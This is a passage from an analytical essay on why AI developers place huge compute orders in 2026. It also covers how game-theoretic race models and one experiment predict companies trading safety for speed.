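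Executives also choose their reasons for their audience, and "our customers are waiting" reassures investors who are worried about a bubble. Anthropic's statement about demand deserves a bit more trust than a podcast remark, because a company can be sued for false statements in a prospectus. But prospectuses also list things that might go wrong, so the warning about losing to rivals doesn't show how much that fear influenced Anthropic's orders.

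### Who has signed contracts with customers?

The companies' finances differ so much that one motive is unlikely to fit them all.

| Company | Spending promised or planned | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $1.08 trillion of commitments; $195–205 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 | Revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026; $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares |
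| Anthropic | About $900 billion of commitments | Revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026; $107.3 billion raised around its November listing |
| OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (Altman, November 2025) | Run rate above $20 billion at the end of 2025 (Altman's forecast); private investors |
| Meta | $135 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 (forecast) | Advertising; up to $95 billion of new shares planned |
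| xAI, now part of SpaceX | $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers | $85.7 billion from SpaceX's listing in June 2026; rent from Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, over three years (announced February 2025) | Online shopping and cloud computing |

Alphabet's commitments equal about two years of its current revenue, while Anthropic's equal about 13 years of its own. Alphabet's figure comes from its third-quarter filing, as reported in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), and may include spending on things other than AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published no comparable accounts and has postponed its listing until 2027.

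The cloud companies can cite customer orders to justify their spending. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon's capital expenditure will reach $285 billion in 2027, partly because OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and Anthropic to 5. They base their estimate for Alphabet on contracts to supply its AI chips. For Meta they cite no outside orders, only its stated intention to keep increasing investment alongside its Superintelligence Labs.

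But many of the orders come from other AI developers. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and $161 billion to equipment leases linked to Broadcom, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It also expects to spend $125–150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD, under deals that don't yet have fixed amounts.

Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue from its own customers in June, according to Kahn, or little more than 1% of what it has agreed to spend. Signed customer contracts therefore explain much of what Amazon and Alphabet are building, but almost none of what Anthropic has promised to pay them.

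Contracts between rivals also suggest that developers aren't driven only by the race. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, which it wouldn't do if beating Anthropic were its only aim. The original contract charged $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus data centres, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, on the investment site Inter.capital. Alphabet sells Anthropic cloud services and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion, so it gains if Anthropic does well. SpaceX may still want to race, since the rent can pay for its own models and it can take back the capacity at 90 days' notice.

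It is harder to infer motive from Chinese companies' spending because American export restrictions limit which chips they can buy. Alibaba's three-year budget is smaller than what Meta spent in 2025 alone, but that doesn't show that Alibaba is less eager to win.

### Are existing customers waiting for compute?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and received $16.29 billion in revenue from them. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept 66% of that revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. It therefore kept about $4.50 for each dollar spent on serving compute, more than twice the $2 in Amodei's toy example.

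With these figures, the newspaper-seller's rule gives a much stronger case for buying early. The developer should buy enough compute to have a 4.5/(4.5 + 1), or 82%, chance of meeting all demand. It should therefore prepare for tenfold growth even if it thinks the chance of that is only one in five. This calculation involves no rivals, but it assumes that prices do not fall and that new customers are as profitable as existing ones.

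A shortage of compute for customers can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic was also using at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and its own work. If it had moved a tenth of that to serving customers, it could have earned about $4 billion more, assuming that enough customers were waiting and that the ratio of revenue to serving costs stayed the same. Anthropic evidently thought that work was worth more than the extra sales.

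A developer that bought computing power early may have expected better models to earn more later, or it may have feared losing its existing customers to a competitor. These motives are hard to separate when the best model keeps its lead for only a few weeks. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi attributes this partly to users disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's newest one was impressive.

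If he is right, a developer has to keep buying research compute just to keep its customers. That would be an ordinary commercial race, like the competition between phone makers. It would give developers a reason to match each other's spending even if none of them expected transformative AI soon.

### Is the money simply cheap?

The autumn of 2026 tested how investors respond when money becomes more expensive. Borrowing costs had risen and AI shares had fallen around the world, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Meta was still trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had agreed its $40 billion chip lease with the investment firm Apollo.

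Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, 21% more than the cash from its operations (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Its shares fell about 11% in after-hours trading (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026). Alphabet kept its spending plan for 2026 anyway, and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said she expected spending to increase significantly in 2027 (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026).

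If cheap money were the main reason for the spending, companies should have begun cutting their plans. But these events cover only a few weeks, and earlier contracts would have prevented sudden cuts.

Some funding also remained cheap. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70–78, and increased the number on offer, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Borrowing would have been less attractive, since some of Anthropic's debt was yielding about 8.5%.

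About a quarter of the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. As in other circular deals, these suppliers may accept terms that an independent investor would refuse.

Available cash alone doesn't explain Anthropic's spending. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. But its commitments are nearly seven times its cash, so it needs either much higher revenue or continued investment. Its suppliers need investors too, and Anthropic warns that it may not receive some of its contracted capacity if its partners can't finance the chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

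Easy financing helps explain how developers can place such large orders, but not why they want the compute. Investors may even be generous because they believe there is a race and want a stake in the winner.

### Can expected returns explain the spending?

Wachter and Wachter explain the spending without a race. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, after covering wear on the equipment and the return investors require. They then calculate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending.

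They start with the capital expenditure of the five biggest builders, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
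| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2027 row is their own estimate because none of the companies had given formal guidance for that year. The total for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion.

They treat the $155 billion spent in 2022 as just enough to replace equipment that wore out. If a quarter of it wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. Now suppose productivity rises to g times its old level, which makes it worthwhile to own g times as much. In the first year the companies replace a quarter of the old stock and add g − 1 times that stock. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock. Their total spending is

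620 × [0.25 + (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25g] = 2,452

which gives g ≈ 2.7. Productivity must therefore rise about 2.7 times for the investment to break even. If it rises less, the companies will have invested too much.

The model can also explain buying before a capability is proven. Wachter and Wachter suppose that in 2028 and 2029 there is a 50% chance each year that productivity will jump by another factor of 2.7 the following year. Companies have to install equipment before they know whether the jump will happen. They would want $2.97 trillion of equipment, 78% more than the $1.67 trillion they would want with no chance of a jump, even though none of them is worried about a rival.

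With two such chances, the probability is 25% for no further jump, 50% for one and 25% for two. By 2030, AI would have added about 5% to GDP with no further jump, 20% with one and 58% with two. With no further jump, yearly investment would later settle at $441 billion, well below the 2026 forecast, and suppliers that had expanded to meet the boom would then have to shrink.

The race explanation has to account for early spending better than this model does, but the model's 2.7 measures what managers seem to believe, not what AI has done. The calculation starts with the spending and solves for the belief that would justify it, so it could justify almost any amount. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble. They also say that a race in which each company hopes to win most of the market could lead to too much investment, and that the current buildout is this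 kind of race.

One test assumes that each company expects to be the sole survivor. Productivity would then have to rise 2.0 times to justify Amazon's spending, 2.5 times for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These gains are still large, but that doesn't rule out a race. Five companies that each plan to be the sole survivor can't all be right, and each might spend less if it expected the others to survive.

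The BIS's estimate of excess spending shows how much difference a race could make. If competition had raised investment to 1.5 times what the returns justify, $1,635 billion of the spending would be justified, and productivity would have to rise only about 1.9 times. If competition had tripled investment, a rise of about 1.2 times would be enough. The same spending is therefore consistent with a large productivity gain and no race, or with a small gain and an intense race.

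Sales could help show which is closer. In the model, the AI sector's output has to rise from $870 billion a year to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. Annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at Anthropic and $123 billion at Google Cloud, and Google's revenue includes some of Anthropic's payments. These figures leave out some of the gain, because AI also raises sales elsewhere, such as in advertising. Even so, output would have to grow a lot in little more than a year to match the model.

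### How early purchases have turned out

Anthropic's experience so far favours buying early. In February 2026 Amodei said the company had bought less compute than it would need for another year of tenfold growth, but in May he said it had planned for tenfold growth. On either account, demand exceeded the plan. Revenue more than doubled in both the first and second quarters, while tenfold growth over a year requires only 78% a quarter.

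Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic links the rise to buying capacity 12–18 months ahead. When that capacity ran out, the company had to use more expensive short-term compute, and revenue per dollar fell.

With hindsight, Anthropic should have ordered more computing power in 2025. But one year of unexpectedly high demand can't show whether a larger order would have been sensible at the time. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in the AI race, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Anthropic's position despite the shortage supports the view of Rao, its finance chief, that a developer can survive buying too little.

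Customers also paid for Anthropic's existing systems, which were useful for programming and office work. Their demand doesn't show that transformative AI is near or that the first company to build it will gain a lasting advantage.

Anthropic is also an unusually successful buyer. xAI may have done less well, since SpaceX is renting the capacity of data centres built for AI to Anthropic, a rival. If xAI lacked customers of its own for that capacity, its own demand wouldn't have justified the early purchase, and renting the capacity out made up for the shortfall. That depended on Anthropic being short of compute at the right time, and SpaceX might have found no tenant if demand for AI had been weak across the industry.

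Compute orders are now far larger than the ones that paid off. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025. Its five largest deals by stated amount will cost an estimated average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, about 1.5 times its current annualized revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending.

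Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, which would be about 4.6-fold growth over a full year. Amodei feared that a developer with a trillion-dollar order would go bankrupt at fivefold growth, which is slightly faster. Anthropic hasn't placed an order that large, and if its revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would reach an annualized $103 billion in little more than three months. At 10% a quarter, it would take just over a year.

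The value of the compute Anthropic has ordered therefore depends on what caused the slowdown. If Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers, the new capacity will help. If customers preferred OpenAI's models, Anthropic needs better research. And if demand for coding tools is close to saturation, which Understanding AI considers possible, Anthropic may have ordered too much.

### What would separate the motives

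Researchers could look at how developers respond when a rival announces a large purchase. If OpenAI announced a new data centre and Meta raised its own spending plan a week later, although Meta's usage and revenue forecasts hadn't changed, that would suggest a race. The evidence would be much weaker if OpenAI had also released an impressive model that week, because Meta might have learned that AI was more valuable than it thought. The best cases would be announcements that reveal a rival's spending but nothing about what its models can do.

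A rival's setback would be even more informative. If OpenAI had to halt its expansion, some of its customers would look for another supplier. A company buying compute to meet demand would then order more, while one buying to keep up with OpenAI could order less. One complication is that in the raffle model, a developer facing extremely high spending by a rival may be close to giving up, and would spend more if the rival cut back.

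A developer's response to losing customers to a better model would also help show whether demand or the race drives its orders. If demand drives them, they should fall, because the developer needs less compute to serve the customers who remain. If it is racing, it may order more for research. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between filings a week apart, as Rijo reported, shortly after Anthropic's growth had slowed. But Anthropic was still growing fast and short of compute, so either motive could explain the increase.

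According to Kahn, Anthropic is trying to move businesses onto multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments. If its compute commitments grow in line with those deals, demand becomes a better explanation for its early spending. If it keeps adding long commitments while most customers can still leave at short notice, it must be relying on sales it expects but hasn't secured, or on the value of being ahead.

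The most direct evidence would be the forecasts that managers used when they approved an order. Most companies keep these private, though lawsuits and regulators sometimes force their release. If managers ordered more compute when they raised their forecast of a rival's spending, and their own sales forecast and financing costs had not changed, they were racing.

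## Do models of the race predict less safety?

A developer in a race has to decide how much time and money to spend on safety. Testing a model for longer, or moving researchers and chips to safety work, gives rivals a chance to get ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies delaying a release for extra testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors.

Most models of the race predict that racing makes a disaster more likely, but they differ on whether developers could restrain themselves. They also suggest that extra compute can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on who buys it.

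### A lead makes room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. That team succeeds with a probability equal to its own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

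Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity could stand for the share of the prize it would miss by coming second.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Just below that level, it succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore cut its safety and overtake if

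s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6. The leader can take more precautions because the second team has less reason to overtake it.

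These percentages depend on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. In this model, a team that abandons all precautions adds exactly 1 to its score. Nobody has measured the equivalent for AI, so the percentages aren't forecasts. If precautions slow developers only a little, even a small lead could be enough for a developer to take many of them.

### More teams and more information

The risk also depends on how many teams compete and what they know about each other. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

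| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means a smaller gap between the best two, which leaves the leader less room for precautions. In this example, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Extra teams don't make the race less safe when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

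More surprisingly, information about capabilities can reduce safety. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities have no reason to cut safety here, because the extra chance of winning no more than offsets the extra danger. If they learn that their capabilities are nearly equal, each has a strong reason to cut safety.

Leading AI developers know roughly where they stand because they can see each other's releases and benchmark scores, and their leads have been short. In this model, this combination is close to the most dangerous situation.

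But the result about information depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft of work published in 2024, allows for luck. In its model, luck reduces what a team gains by cutting corners, and public information is often safer than private information because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

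Emery and his co-authors also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the total risk rises. Teams that are behind tend to take fewer precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the precautions of others.

### What a compute purchase does to the lead

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as fixed before the race starts. If compute adds to capability, a purchase's effect on safety depends on whether it widens the lead. Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1, and a large order adds 0.2 to the buyer's capability.

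| Who buys | Lead afterwards | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.3 | 70% |
| Only the leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both | 0.3 | 70% |
| Only the second team | 0.1 | 90% |

A purchase of compute allows more safety if it widens the lead, but if the rival matches it, both developers have spent money and safety stays the same. The log-linear curve gives the same result if capability means a model's score, because two developers that both double their compute improve by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change.

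The most dangerous purchase is therefore the one that lets a follower catch up, but a follower that fears losing its customers has good commercial reasons to make it.

The leader's purchase makes the race safer only if the leader spends the extra time on precautions. In the model it always does, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real developer could use a wider lead to win more customers, or it might not know that it has one. A rival may also place an order of its own before the leader's compute arrives. A large bill could also push the buyer to release its models sooner, which is one of the subjects of *Do compute commitments weaken safety in practice?*

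### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to transformative AI. In their model, each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom". When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

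There is also a critical number of firms, above which they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. For example, suppose that successful AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers. There is a 25% chance of doom, which would cost every firm 60. If n identical firms compete, AGI is worth on average

0.75 × 100/n − 0.25 × 60 = 75/n − 15

to each of them. With three firms this is 10, and with ten it is −7.5. The critical number is five.

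Each of the ten firms would prefer that nobody build AGI. But a firm that quits gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if a competitor causes doom. Such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Dziuda says in a 2026 account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

Giving every firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI closer. It also makes doom less likely below the critical number and more likely above it.

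The value of delay probably explains the difference. If AGI is ten years away and firms shift a tenth of what they spend on speed to safety, AGI arrives about 13 months later. If the firms had twice the resources, AGI would be five years away, and the same shift would delay it by less than seven months. Three firms that expect to gain from AGI dislike delay, so they lose less by shifting spending to safety when the delay is shorter. The effect is the opposite for ten firms that expect to lose from AGI, because they welcome delay and a shorter one gives them less reason to slow down.

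A large compute order can therefore be good for safety in an industry with a few developers and bad for it in a crowded one. It is hard to say which kind of industry exists today, because the critical number depends on how likely doom is. If the chance of doom in the example were 10% instead of 25%, the critical number would be 15. If it were 50%, even two firms would race towards an outcome they expected to leave them worse off.

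The effects of policy also depend on circumstances. A limit on compute could reduce safety where there are only a few developers, because they would have less to spend on it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though a few protected companies could charge customers more. A government project that put safety first might encourage private developers to be more careful.

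A single developer can also help by committing to a slower, safer approach, as long as its rivals believe it. They should then slow down as well, and all may end up better off. The same reasoning suggests a selfish motive for companies that ask for regulation while spending billions on AI, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

### When a larger catastrophe doesn't deter

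In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that developers would keep racing however bad the possible catastrophe was. His model has two players, each of which can deploy AGI now or let the other go first.

Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of working safely. Success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the follower. Failure costs each player 200, and the leader also pays 10 to develop the system. The average payoffs are:

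- **Leading:** 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60
- **Following:** 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 200 = −100

Both players expect to lose, but the follower expects to lose more because it suffers the same catastrophe as the leader and has no chance of the prize. Each player should therefore try to deploy first.

If the loss from the catastrophe is 400 instead, leading is worth −160 and following is worth −200. Leading is still better by 40 because the leader and the follower bear the additional loss equally. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

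If the loss from a catastrophe is 200, a player prefers leading to following whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but expects to gain from deploying only when it is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the loss is 400, the region extends from 20 to 420, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss.

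Someone who cared equally about both players would wait until the prize was worth 420, even with the smaller catastrophe. That figure doesn't include the harm to people other than the players.

A player that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's has 40%, following is worth −120 instead of −100. The player should then deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing, because leading would be worth −110 on average. Both players could believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them would be wrong.

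### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan's argument relies on the rival deploying if the player holds back. Let q be the chance that it does. If neither deploys, there is no prize and no catastrophe, so waiting is worth −100q on average. Waiting is better than deploying if

−100q > −60

which means q < 60%. If the catastrophe costs 400, waiting is better as long as q is below 80%. The size of the catastrophe does affect a player that thinks its rival might hold back. It stops mattering only if the player is certain that its rival will deploy.

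If each player expects the other to hold back, neither wants to deploy, because deploying is worth −60 and holding back is worth 0. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a player's own behaviour affects q, since racing makes its opponents more likely to race. A player that treats its rival's deployment as inevitable may therefore help cause it.

Tan also compares leading and following at the same moment, which leaves out what the players could gain by waiting. In his model, the chance of success rises with research time τ according to

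π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ measures how quickly safety research pays off. If research so far has brought the chance to 50%, doing the same amount again would bring it to 75%. Leading would then be worth 15 and following −50. If both players waited and each then had an equal chance of leading, they would average −17.5, which is much better than −60. Waiting would be worth the risk as long as the chance of the rival deploying in the meantime was below about 52%.

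### When restraint can be stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a more hopeful result. Its model has two countries, but the same reasoning could apply to companies. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives safety a lower priority. Being first to AGI is worth A, and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c because of the danger this creates.

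If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, a country's average payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains 20 and pays c. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

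If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 50 instead of 60, so neither wants to accelerate if it expects the other to hold back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it would get 30 instead of 10.

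This model contains Tan's cancellation effect, since a player whose rival accelerates gains 20 by doing the same, whatever c is. In both models, then, shared danger can't restrain a player that is certain its rival will race. The models differ on whether players have that certainty. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way, in which each player should expect the other to keep accelerating.

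The greater the danger, c, the less a country needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. With c at 30, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is less than one in three. With c at 100, it should hold back if that chance is below 80%. Restraint also requires the countries to agree about the danger. If one of them puts c at only 10, it will accelerate, and a rival that puts c at 30 should then accelerate too.

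A large compute order could undermine this trust, because a rival may see it as a sign that the buyer intends to race. The buyer could say the equipment is only for serving its customers, but much of it could also train a new model.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. A country that accelerates can then expect its rival to retaliate by accelerating in every later round. Suppose c is 10, which made restraint impossible when the countries chose only once. In each round before AGI, a country earns 5 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 8 if it accelerates alone. The countries can then sustain mutual restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 50%.

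As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country that cheats, so restraint is likely to fail when it matters most. The threat of punishment also works only if countries can detect that a rival has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Tan thinks verification would help early in a race but could be dangerous near the end, because a player that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system.

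### Charging the leader or sharing the prize

If players can't trust each other to hold back, a regulator could change what they gain from deploying first. Tan suggests the leader post money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would lose the money if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The follower would pay nothing, so no matching cost would offset the leader's.

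Tan calculates that the liability should be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, so that the leader takes both players' losses into account. In the example, that is 400, or four times the prize. He accepts that nobody could post enough to cover global ruin, and considers the idea more useful for disasters that are severe but survivable.

A smaller amount could still change the decision. In Tan's formula, the leader pays only if its AGI fails, which has a 50% chance, so a liability of 80 would lower the value of leading from −60 to −100, the same as following. But under the scheme he describes, the leader loses its money for deploying without a certificate, even if nothing goes wrong, so 40 would have the same effect.

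Prize-sharing reduces what a developer loses by coming second. One version is a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to distribute exceptional profits. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would make leading and following equally attractive. The share would have to be about 48% for the players to wait as long as someone who cared about both of them would want.

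Developers are unlikely to agree to give away nearly half of such a large prize, but a smaller share might be enough. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model of Armstrong and colleagues to firms. If the winner must give a third of the prize to the loser, the loser gets half as much as the winner, which has the same effect on safety as an enmity of 0.5. For the two fully informed teams, this cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Before the teams know who is ahead, each expects to receive 39% of the prize, up from 29%.

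Even a team that knows it is ahead may benefit from sharing the prize. With a lead of 0.3, sharing leaves it with two-thirds of the prize but raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.6, so its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A team with a lead of more than two-thirds would do better to refuse. In this model, short leads make a race more dangerous but make it easier to get the leader to share.

A company might still break its promise to share after winning the race, when it would have the most to gain from doing so. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead proposes an intermediary that helps laboratories share compute and data. The intermediary would charge them a fee to cover the added risk from the faster progress that sharing would bring, and would exclude cheaters from later deals.

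### Keeping pace with safety research

Developers can slow down until safety research catches up, as Amodei proposed in September 2026. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

In the model, each firm can set its speed anywhere between a complete pause and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

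The danger depends on the more capable firm, so the leader can reduce it by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player that holds back does not reduce the danger.

Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and that safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If the firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 10% a year. When racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms do better to keep pace if that risk is greater than

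(1 − g) × 20% = 10%

Mutual restraint can be unstable even when both firms prefer it, because either might gain by getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

A risk that is low for the firms could be very dangerous for everyone else. In the example, both firms would rather race if the risk of disaster were 5% a year, even though racing would then have a 39% chance of causing one within ten years. They would accept this risk because they count only the profits they would lose. If they also cared about the harm to others, restraint would be easier to sustain.

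Faster safety research helps because firms give up less speed to keep pace with it. If it moved at 80% of the maximum speed instead of 50%, both firms would prefer to keep pace whenever the yearly risk exceeded 4%. But even if safety research moved almost as fast as capabilities, each firm might still race if it expected the other to.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information can be dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, whereas the firms in this model can watch each other and threaten to start racing again.

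In this model, neither firm pays anything to develop AI, so a pause doesn't reduce their profits. A developer with large compute commitments would have to keep paying for them during a pause. If it had been counting on better models to cover those payments, it might not be able to afford a long one. Early spending could therefore make pausing harder even when both developers would prefer to pause.

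*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much each of several pressures adds to the case for racing. *What would make it rational to slow down?* uses that paper's comparison with a common rule.

### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

All of these models assume that competitors calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In the experiment, each person ran a company racing to develop a technology.

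In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 units more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players didn't know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything a winning or tied player had earned. Players who chose Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on their group, and those who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

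Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict who would choose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The higher risk may have made so little difference partly because the game's design made an occasional Unsafe choice worthwhile in every group. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, it would create only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for choosing Safe every time.

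The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what each side expects of the other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

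Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Because they had no group that played without a rival, they also can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when one competitor's mistake could ruin everyone.

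## Do compute commitments weaken safety in practice?

As in that experiment, there is no comparison group without rivals. Every frontier developer has both competitors and large compute bills, so either could be the reason one of them shortens a safety test. To attribute the decision to the bills, one would have to show that the developer would have been more careful if it had faced the same rivals but could have cancelled its contracts.

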